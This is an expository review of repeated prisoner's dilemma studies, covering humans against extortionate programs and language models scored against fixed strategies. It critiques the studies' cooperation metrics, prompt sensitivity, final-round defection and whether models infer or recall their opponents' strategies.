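The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students played 500 rounds and had information about the program. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, though students cooperated about equally with both (68% and 65%). Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and over the final 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13 points a round, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.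 When students played 500 rounds without the information, their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over time and the generous program earned more. When they played 60 rounds with the information, the two programs earned about the same.

The extortioner was successful but not a good partner. By the linear relation, the students who knew about it and played 500 rounds averaged about 1.65 points against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

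Telling people that they face a fixed program removes two reasons to refuse its terms. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand fairness less from a machine than from a person. Refusal also can't persuade a fixed program to offer better terms, as it might a person. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which a payoff-maximising extortioner does best by conceding a fair split. A participant who doesn't know whether the partner can learn therefore has a sound reason to hold out, though against a fixed script that choice looks like a mistake.

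Experiments in which people do the extorting support this caution about scripts. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

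In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extortioners' partners still cooperated in 59% of rounds but earned only 16.1 cents a round. The threat of being replaced may make people comply, and a scripted extortioner that cannot replace its partners lacks that threat.

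### Language models against the same programs

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, gave the four programs of Hilbe and colleagues to language models as part of a wider evaluation that also covers reputation and groups. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds with each program. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and told the model to maximise its total score. Jung and colleagues calculated two measures:

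- *Regime discrimination* is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones.
- *Conditional cooperation drop* is its cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus its rate after it cooperated and the program defected.

The five models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and have publicly available weights. Three are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, and two are instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Jung and colleagues also ran one model of each kind with a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total.

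| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

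Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models tend towards "passive compliance" and that reasoning models favour short-term gain, but the two types differ less clearly than that. Olmo, a reasoning model, distinguishes between the programs no better than Gemma. The paper's summary table compares the reminder results, which come from one model of each type, with group averages. Reasoning models therefore appear to rise from +0.29 to +0.80, although Qwen, the one tested with the reminder, started at +0.53. For Llama, the table shows a change in the wrong direction, because the reminder moved both its scores slightly towards zero.

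Three fixed players show what the first measure rewards. The table gives their expected results over 30 rounds with the strong programs.

| Player | Cooperation with extortioner | Cooperation with generous program | Regime discrimination | Points with extortioner | Points with generous program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 | 55 | 90 |
| Tit for tat | 7% | 100% | +0.93 | 33 | 90 |
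| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30 | 69 |

The goal in the prompt is the highest total score, and always cooperate achieves this with both programs except for the points it could gain by defecting in the final round. Yet its regime discrimination is zero, the same as always defect's, and Jung and colleagues treat low regime discrimination as a failure to respond to the partner. Tit for tat earns 22 points less than always cooperate with the extortioner, but its regime discrimination is almost the maximum. The students in the 2014 experiment would have a regime discrimination of about +0.34, close to DeepSeek's and well below Qwen's, so a higher value does not mean more human-like behaviour either.

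The measure is also ambiguous about the reminder's effect. With the reminder, Qwen's cooperation with the generous programs became high and stable, but its cooperation with the extortioners collapsed quickly, as it did without the reminder. A model that had learned to maximise its total payoff would have cooperated with the extortioners too, so the reminder made Qwen more reciprocal but no better at maximising its payoff.

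When Qwen played without the reminder, its written reasoning explains some of its defections. In one round it estimated that the program would cooperate half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, and defected. The calculation is right for a single round but assumes that the program's moves don't depend on Qwen's.

### Separating the motives

Agents with opposite characters can cooperate with an extortioner at the same rate. An agent may cooperate because it has worked out that this gives it the highest payoff, because it wants its partner to do well, or because it goes along with any partner. Two students in each extortion group cooperated throughout the last ten rounds and said afterwards that they had wanted to establish mutual cooperation, although most had realised that their opponent was rather selfish. An agent that refuses may resent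 the unequal split, or may never have discovered that cooperating would raise its own payoff.

An evaluator can separate some of these motives with extra probes. One of the best comes from Press and Dyson's result, because the same mathematics allows a script to fix the other player's average score at any value from 1 to 3. A script with the probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 holds the tested agent at 2 points a round in the long run, whatever it does. The agent's choices then affect only the script's score, which is 3.67 a round if the agent always cooperates and 0.75 if it always defects. Even in a 30-round match, the agent's expected average stays within 0.13 of 2. A payoff maximiser therefore has almost no reason to cooperate with this script, but a generous agent does.

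| Possible motive | Response to an extortioner | Added probe | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximising | Cooperates | Always defect | Soon defects |
| Generosity | Cooperates | Script that fixes the agent's score at 2 | Keeps cooperating |
| Habitual compliance | Cooperates | Swap the letters that stand for the two moves | Keeps choosing the old letter |
| Resentment of unfairness | Refuses | Leave the partner's points out of the instructions | Starts cooperating |
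| Failure to adapt | Refuses | State that steady cooperation earns 1.91 a round and steady defection 1 | Starts cooperating |

Hiding the partner's points removes the visible inequality without changing the incentives, though the agent still sees every defection. If the evaluator states the long-run averages, the agent doesn't have to learn them, so an agent that still refuses probably has another motive, such as fairness or hope of a better offer. The evaluator can test for that hope by also telling the agent that the partner's rule will never change.

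Generosity and compliance are the hardest pair to tell apart. Swapping the letters that label the moves identifies an agent that has only learned to answer "C", but an agent that defers to its partners and one that cares about them could still make identical moves in all of these matches.

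## Language models scored against fixed strategies

Akata and colleagues popularised repeated games as a test for language models in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. They used scripts such as tit for tat as benchmark opponents. Later researchers did the same and copied their prompt format.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) is one of the broadest of these studies. In it, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games over 51,906 matches. Ten of the games test cooperation. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. The other three involve a shared resource, a split restaurant bill and a crowded bar. The roster for the prisoner's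 dilemmas has 13 hand-coded strategies.

Sixteen of the models, mostly small and cheap, played against the scripts, each other and copies of themselves, with five matches for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times more per match, played only against the scripts, once for each combination.

### What the models read

In every round, the prompt gives the model the rules, the full history of the match and the current round number, then asks it to choose a move. The rules describe the payoffs in sentences and state the total number of rounds, which is ten in most games. The moves have neutral names such as Option J and Option F, so a model can't simply react to the word "cooperate". The paper's example prompt sets no goal, which leaves the model to decide whether to pursue points, fairness or the other player's welfare.

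It is unclear whether the letters J and F kept the same meanings throughout a match. The main text says that the order of the two options changes at random between rounds, but the supplement adds that the cooperative move might be J in one round and F in the next. If the letters did change meaning, a model could easily misread the history.

### Cooperation rates and the opponents behind them

The 25 models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions but very differently in cooperation games. The table gives each model's cooperation rate overall, in rounds after the opponent cooperated, and in rounds after the opponent defected.

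| Model | Opponents | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Scripts and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Scripts | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Scripts and models | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Scripts and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
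| Llama 3.3 70B | Scripts and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Scripts and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

According to the supplement, the overall rates average over all ten cooperation games and every opponent a model met, although some of the paper's figures label them as prisoner's dilemma results. The headline range of 1.5% to 71.5% therefore compares a model that played both scripts and other models with one that played only scripts.

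The 16 models that played each other may not have been scored against the same opponents either. The match counts of all 25 models add up to exactly 51,906, so Affonso apparently counted each match between two models under only one of them. Among the 16, the counts fall from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, by an average of 200 from one model to the next. Five matches in each of 38 games make 190 matches per opponent, so each model probably has one fewer counted opponent than the model before it. If so, Qwen's rate comes almost entirely from matches against scripts and copies of itself, while Gemini's also includes matches against the 15 other models.

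Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capability, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's four frontier models. However, Haiku's opponents also cooperated less, in 50% of the first nine rounds compared with 72% for the opponents of Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku had kept its own response rates to cooperation and defection but met Opus's mix of opponent moves, it would have cooperated in 0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1%, or about 51%, of rounds 2 to 10, instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68% of those rounds, so the correction removes nearly half of the gap. It probably removes too much, because scripts such as tit for tat cooperate more with Opus in response to Opus's own cooperation.

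Separate results for each script would avoid this problem. Affonso presents them in a heatmap for the standard prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with the always-cooperate script, although defecting would have earned more, and their cooperation dropped sharply with the always-defect script. Models such as GPT-5 Nano cooperated little with any script. The paper's main conclusions, however, rely on the averages.

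### Sorting models by their responses

Affonso sorts the models by the last two columns of the table. The main types are:

- *Strict reciprocators* cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. All six Anthropic models are in this group.
- *Grudge-holders* also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. The three Gemini 3 models are in this group.
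- *Unconditional defectors* rarely cooperate after either move. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are in this group.
- *Anti-reciprocators* cooperate more after defection than after cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one.

Models between these types count as moderate or weak reciprocators. Whether a model falls into the first or second type can depend on a single move. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after defection in 5 of 181 moves (2.8%), and a sixth cooperative move would have taken it above 3%. GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

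The paper compares strict reciprocators to tit for tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger, but the measure can't distinguish the two strategies, because both always defect immediately after a defection. An evaluator could distinguish them by counting only rounds where the opponent cooperated in the previous round but defected before that. The script above that defects only in round 3 would produce such rounds.

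The final round also distorts these rates. A model that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth will cooperate after at most eight of its opponent's nine cooperative moves, or 89%. The Gemini models' lower rates after cooperation may partly reflect how they behave at the end of the match.

### Thirteen scripts with near-duplicates

The next table lists the roster for the prisoner's dilemma. The last two columns show in how many of ten rounds tit for tat and grim trigger would cooperate if each took the tested model's place.

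| Script | First move | Rule after that | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | Copies the last move | 10 | 10 |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperate | Copies, but forgives 10% of defections | 10 | 10 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Defect | Copies the last move | 5 | 1 |
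| Mirror | Not stated | Copies the last move | 10 | 10 |
| Reverse tit for tat | Defect | Plays the opposite of the last move | 5 | 1 |
| Anti-mirror | Not stated | Plays the opposite of the last move | 5 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defects forever after one defection | 10 | 10 |
| Pavlov | Not stated | Cooperates if both players just made the same move | 10 | 10 |
| Gradual | Not stated | Punishes with longer and longer runs of defection | 10 | 10 |
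| Soft majority | Not stated | Cooperates if the opponent has mostly cooperated | 10 | 10 |
| Random | Either | Flips a coin | 5.5 | 2 |
| Average | | | 78% | 66% |

The table is based on the assumption that Pavlov, gradual, soft majority and mirror open by cooperating, as the first three normally do, and that anti-mirror opens by defecting.

Mirror duplicates tit for tat if it opens by cooperating and suspicious tit for tat if it opens by defecting, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* defines those two strategies so that they differ only in the first round. Anti-mirror is the same as reverse tit for tat, except possibly in its opening move.

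Each script contributes 1/13, or 7.7%, of the average. Mirror and its duplicate together count for 15%, as do the two scripts that invert the last move. Four of the 13 scripts are forms of tit for tat: Mirror, its duplicate, and the generous and suspicious versions. Like the identical strategies in the Axelrod library, these duplicates give one kind of partner extra weight without adding much information.

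Mirror's unspecified first move also affects the results. If mirror opens by defecting, tit for tat's average falls from 78% to 74% and grim trigger's from 66% to 59%. Both drops are larger than the differences among Anthropic's four frontier models, which are all within 2.5 points of each other. Every model presumably played the same version of mirror, so their ranking is more reliable than their rates.

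A model that never defects first would see eight of the 13 scripts cooperate in every round, so neither the model nor the evaluator could tell those eight apart. The roster tests such a model mostly through the other five.

High cooperation can also reflect poor play. Against always cooperate, always defect, the coin-flipper and the two inverting scripts, a player earns the most by defecting in every round. Over ten rounds with reverse tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 46 points and one who always cooperates earns nothing. A model that keeps cooperating with this script may be generous or may have missed the pattern, and either would raise its cooperation rate. A player who knew every script and wanted only points would cooperate in roughly half of all rounds.

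### The final round

The prompt gives the number of rounds, so the model has enough information to tell when the opponent can no longer punish a defection. The table shows how often some models cooperated in the first, ninth and tenth rounds of the cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
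| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a strategic exploiter and Claude Opus 4.6 a terminal cooperator, meaning a model that appears to value cooperation for its own sake. In the experiments the paper cites, people typically cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Opus's 57% does not have to come from its values. On the same assumptions as before, tit for tat, which has no values, would cooperate with 65% of the 13 scripts in round 10, and grim trigger would cooperate with 62%. Both would exceed the paper's 50% threshold for terminal cooperators, whichever way mirror and anti-mirror open. A model that ignores the approaching end and keeps responding to its opponent's last move would produce similar figures. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not apply the reasoning that favours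 defecting at the end.

That reasoning is called backward induction. If both players will defect in round 10 anyway, cooperation in round 9 can't earn a reward, so they should defect there too, and so on back to round 1. The argument depends on the opponent reasoning the same way, which a script does not do. Over ten rounds with tit for tat, defecting throughout earns 14 points, cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting only in round 10 earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro's late defection is therefore the best response to tit for tat, while a model that applied backward induction all the way to round 1 would earn less than half as much.

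When models know the match length, their scores therefore reflect both their willingness to cooperate and their ability to work out when defection is safe. Evaluators can remove the known final round by giving every round a 10% chance of being the last. Matches still average ten rounds and steady cooperation with tit for tat earns 30 points on average, but a single defection followed by a return to cooperation lowers the expected total to 29.3. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a 2025 study with this kind of design. Researchers at King's College London and the University of Oxford ran seven tournaments that included tit for tat and grim trigger, and told the models the probability that the game would end. Many other studies still announce the match length, including Jung and colleagues' experiment with extortionate programs.

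### Changing the wording while the scripts stay the same

Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not run these checks at scale. The results therefore rest on one style of prompt. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should test how much their findings depend on such choices. They published a fuller audit, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, that October.

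The audit uses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Four models each play against tit for tat, a coin-flipper, always cooperate and always defect, and also against a copy of themselves. Ye and colleagues change one part of the prompt at a time and run 30 matches under each condition:

- *Persona.* The model is a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns. The description comes as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.
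- *Game instructions.* The moves are either "cooperate" and "defect", or "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", or choices that differ in risk.
- *Memory.* The history of the match comes as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

Ye and colleagues measure the effect with scripts by averaging the absolute value of the change in cooperation rate across the four scripts. For pairs, they use the change in the pair's cooperation rate. In each table cell, the first number is the shift with scripts and the second is the shift in pairs, both in percentage points.

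| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | 27.1 / 75.2 | 31.5 / 77.7 | 7.0 / 35.7 | 10.1 / 1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | 58.9 / 1.2 | 42.9 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 36.0 | 5.5 / 7.7 |
| Instructions: standard to moral | 11.7 / 19.3 | 5.8 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 9.0 | 1.6 / 2.2 |
| Instructions: standard to risk | 12.7 / 4.7 | 8.6 / 3.3 | 2.4 / 7.5 | 7.2 / 6.7 |
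| Memory: table to sentences with statistics | 3.0 / 4.3 | 8.9 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 13.8 | 1.2 / 0.5 |

Ye and colleagues highlight the first row, where pairs of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% when it was written as a list. The shift was much smaller against scripts, and they conclude that interaction between models can amplify a small change in wording.

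The second row shows the opposite for the same model. Changing the paragraph to a table barely affected pairs of GPT-5.2 but moved its cooperation with scripts by an average of 59 points. At least three of the four scripts must have contributed, since each can account for at most 100 points. A test that used only pairs would have missed this shift. Pairs may have changed little because two copies that both start by cooperating have little reason to stop. Of the audit's 48 comparisons, nine showed a clearly larger shift in pairs, 15 showed a clearly larger shift with scripts, and 24 showed no clear difference. The paper did not adjust these counts for the number of comparisons.

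When the persona changed from a paragraph to a list, pairs of GPT-5.2 earned 1.48 fewer points per round, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.49, Gemini lost 0.78, and DeepSeek lost only 0.01. Changes to the instructions moved pair payoffs by at most 0.42 points, and changes to memory by at most 0.29. Against every script except tit for tat, a model always earns more by cooperating less, so the same fall in cooperation can lower its payoff in a pair and raise it against most of these scripts.

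Some of the audit's prompts differ in more than format. The list and the table both give "stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction, while the paragraph mentions competitiveness only in passing. This could explain why Gemini pairs responded almost identically to the list and the table. It can't explain the results for GPT-5.2 pairs, which cooperated about 97% of the time with the table. The risk version of the instructions also describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, although a cooperator can end a round with nothing and a defector always earns at least 1 point.

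The audit also counts a reply as a defection if the program can't find a valid move in it after one retry. If a new format produces more unreadable replies, the model will seem less cooperative. Affonso instead excluded matches with unreadable replies, which made up less than 1% of the total.

### What stays the same between models

Scripted co-players make it easier to find the cause of changes like these, because only the tested model receives the new wording. When two copies of the model played each other, both received the new persona, so part of the shift comes from each copy reacting to the other's changed behaviour.

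A fixed strategy applies the same rule to every model but doesn't always make the same moves. Always cooperate and always defect do make the same moves against every model. Tit for tat cooperates for all ten rounds with a cooperative model and mostly defects against an uncooperative one. The moves of the coin-flipper and generous tit for tat depend partly on chance, which matters when a frontier model plays each script only once. Affonso's nine frontier models have between 56 and 90 matches each in the cooperation games, so some averages must leave out matches that others include.

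Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Among models tested only against scripts, cooperation rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso warns that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure is wrong because it is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate (50.3%) to GPT-5 Nano's (1.5%). GPT-5 Mini defects 94% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50%, so GPT-5 Mini defects slightly less than twice as often.

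Ye and colleagues tested older models than the newest ones in Affonso's study, so their audit doesn't show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and again found substantial differences between models.

Repeating the tests for each new model would be cheap. All of Affonso's matches cost less than $2,000, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most expensive models, averaged about 15 cents a match. At that price, playing all 13 scripts 30 times with each of three persona formats would take 1,170 matches and cost about $180.

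## Whether language models recognise a scripted opponent

A language model may know scripts such as tit for tat before the first round, because it has learned from large amounts of text like the textbooks, encyclopaedias and public Axelrod library code in which they appear. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) write in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that the models know a great deal about the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers noticed when using one to help write their code.

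Recognising the game or the opponent could distort a language model's cooperation score. A model that recognises the game may give the textbook answer, such as cooperating first and then reciprocating, without checking whether it suits the payoffs in the prompt. A model that recognises the opponent may exploit it, as the coded probing program exploited the always-cooperate strategy. In both cases the score is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a partner it can't identify.

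A model can also infer an opponent's strategy from its moves, without recalling it from memory. A player who defects once and sees the partner defect in the next round can suspect that the partner is copying its moves, even without having heard of tit for tat. The clearest way to tell inference from memory is to change something, such as the payoffs, the names of the moves or the script itself, so that a model relying on memory would get it wrong.

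### Tracking a model's belief about its opponent

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked a model's guesses about its opponent as it reasoned. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model with public weights, which played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripts. The prompt gave the usual payoffs and the previous ten rounds, and used the words "cooperate" and "defect", but did not name the game or the scripts. It called the opponent "fixed", which could hint that the opponent follows a rule.

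The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types the opponent was, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with the answers after all of it.

| Opponent | Right type, before | Right type, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
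|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Coin-flipper | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model quickly identified the two scripts that never change their move. Against always defect, the correct type had an average probability of 0.90 in the first ten rounds. Against always cooperate, the average was 0.65 in the first ten rounds, 0.98 in the next ten and 1.0 in the last ten. Within a single round, the model's belief typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning against always cooperate and 88% of the way through against tit for tat.

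Defection rose with this belief. Against the always cooperate strategy, the average probability of defecting was 0.60 in the first ten rounds, 0.92 in the next ten and 0.98 in the last ten. In one game the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. It earned 136 points and its partner earned 21; cooperating throughout would have earned it 90. In a round that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined closely, the model decided to defect about five sentences after it settled on the opponent's type.

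A model like this cooperates at a lower rate in longer matches. If the probabilities are treated as rates, it cooperates with the always-cooperate script in 40% of rounds in a ten-round match and 17% in a thirty-round match. By contrast, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated with this script in every round of Affonso's matches.

The model did worst with tit for tat. Its average belief in the right type fell from 0.56 to 0.43 over the game, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73, although the best reply is to cooperate. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit for tat as always defect. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong type, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning.

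Some mistakes in identifying a scripted opponent are reasonable. A record of ten rounds of mutual defection looks the same for tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect. Cooperating once would lose the model 1 point but separate tit for tat from the other two, because only tit for tat would cooperate in the next round. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes choosing how much history to include in the prompt by testing a model against always defect, but a record long enough to identify that script may be too short to identify tit for tat.

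The high scores for choosing the best move against grim trigger and the coin-flipper do not show that the model recognised either strategy. Defecting is the best move against the coin-flipper whether or not the model identifies it. Against grim trigger, defecting becomes the best move only after the model has defected and lost the chance of mutual cooperation.

The study is good evidence that the model inferred its opponent's type from the moves, because the model's belief changed with the record and was least reliable where the record was ambiguous. It can't rule out that the model also relied on memory, since the payoffs and the names of the moves are the textbook ones, the multiple-choice question supplied the five types, and the model sometimes mentioned tit for tat in its reasoning. According to the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, but every game lasted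 30 rounds. Only about one game in 31,000 would last that long by chance, so a careful reasoner could have suspected that the setting was artificial.

### What models write about opponents and horizons

Payne and Alloui-Cros, of King's College London and Oxford, ran the seven tournaments mentioned earlier. In six of them, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, played 276 matches in a round robin. High scorers then gained copies and low scorers lost them, and the process continued for five phases. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, stated the probability that the match would end after each round, and asked them to explain their reasoning before every move.

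One of the scripts, called Bayesian, is designed to recognise its opponent. After each move it updates the probabilities that it faces tit for tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and then plays the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other player.

The next table shows how often the newer models cooperated as the chance of the match ending rose. The last two columns give the average points per match for a player who always cooperates or always defects against tit for tat, ignoring the tournaments' 30-round limit.

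| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 4 | 5.3 |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed at 75%, which fits the payoffs, because defecting then earns more even against tit for tat. Gemini held 16 of the 24 places at the end of that tournament. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than in any other tournament and had been eliminated by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected the smaller differences.

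The models wrote almost 32,000 explanations, and two other language models classified a tenth of them. About 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's models referred to the length of the match. Gemini and OpenAI's models each discussed the opponent in about three-quarters of their explanations. One classifier counted only explanations that guessed the opponent's type, while the other counted any reaction to its moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not measure how often the models guessed the right script.

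Individual explanations show both inference and memory:

- After an opponent had alternated between cooperation and defection for seven moves, Gemini predicted a defection and defected. The pattern was in the record, so it could make this prediction without knowing the script.
- After six rounds of cooperation from Pavlov, Gemini wrote that it faced either always cooperate or something like tit for tat. Both guesses were wrong, but all three scripts would have made the same moves.
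- In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini once opened by cooperating because tit for tat "has proven to be highly effective". It had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.3. This is the textbook answer, although it would have been sensible in a four-round match.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason instead of recalling. They argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents create situations that no text describes, that models exposed to the same literature play differently from one another, and that the models' explanations change with the opponent's behaviour. These are good arguments against the models replaying memorised matches, but weaker ones against their recalling general advice, such as the lesson that short matches favour defection, which comes from the same literature as tit for tat. Gemini's play in the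 tournaments responds to the stated chance of ending, but the results can't show whether it worked out that response or had read about it.

They also treat the written explanation as the process that produces the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' results partly support this, since their model's choice changed as it reasoned. But the researchers also estimated, from the model's internal layers, which words it was disposed to produce. Words about punishment appeared in these estimates but not in the written reasoning in 71% of rounds, and words about exploitation did so in 74%. An explanation that never mentions the opponent's type is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't identified it.

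### A tournament against 240 classic strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a much larger roster of 240 classic strategies, apparently from the Axelrod library. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. They report that language models did as well as the best classic strategies or better, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", a unit they do not explain. They don't name the models. Their prompt names the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the models may have drawn on what they had learned about the game in training.

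A second experiment switched the opponent's strategy during the match. This is a useful test of inference, because a model that has identified its opponent as a known script must notice when the script changes. According to the results table, models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and ten human participants took 5.4, but according to the introduction, the models were slower.

Other figures are also hard to believe. Against opponents that never switched, the models supposedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25 points. If these are averages over the same rounds, the models could have earned at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points. The appendix also states that suspicious tit for tat never retaliates, although it copies every defection. Until someone repeats the work with named models and published data, the paper is poor evidence for either inference or memory.

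### Renamed games and altered payoffs

The best evidence that models play from memory comes from changing the game. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the payoffs of the two moves, so that "defect" became the move that benefits both players if both choose it. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo each chose an opening move 20 times per condition. The table shows how often they chose "defect", or its neutral stand-in Y, after reasoning step by step.

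| Prompt | GPT-4o, usual payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral-Nemo, usual payoffs | Mistral-Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves out the name but keeps the prisoners and moves | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Uses X, Y and dollar losses | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", which is the selfish move under the swapped payoffs. An evaluator who counted labels would have recorded perfect cooperation. Selfishness could explain this choice in the swapped game but not in an ordinary single round, and the models' reasoning cited tit for tat's rule of cooperating first. When the moves were labelled X and Y, both models mostly chose the mutually beneficial move, whichever letter stood for it.

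Reasoning did not always help. In the version without the name, GPT-4o switched to "defect" under the swapped payoffs 70% of the time when it answered directly, twice as often as when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recognised the dilemma and filled in some of the usual payoffs. Ong recorded only first moves, so these results concern memory of the game, not of an opponent.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, also altered payoffs, using 12 open-weight models that played copies of themselves. In one variant, cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, but three of ten models still defected in the final round. One of them, Qwen3-32B, never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if the usual incentive to defect at the end still applied. Bin Tareaf separately asked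 each model whether it could name the game from the instructions, and the answers did not predict its behaviour.

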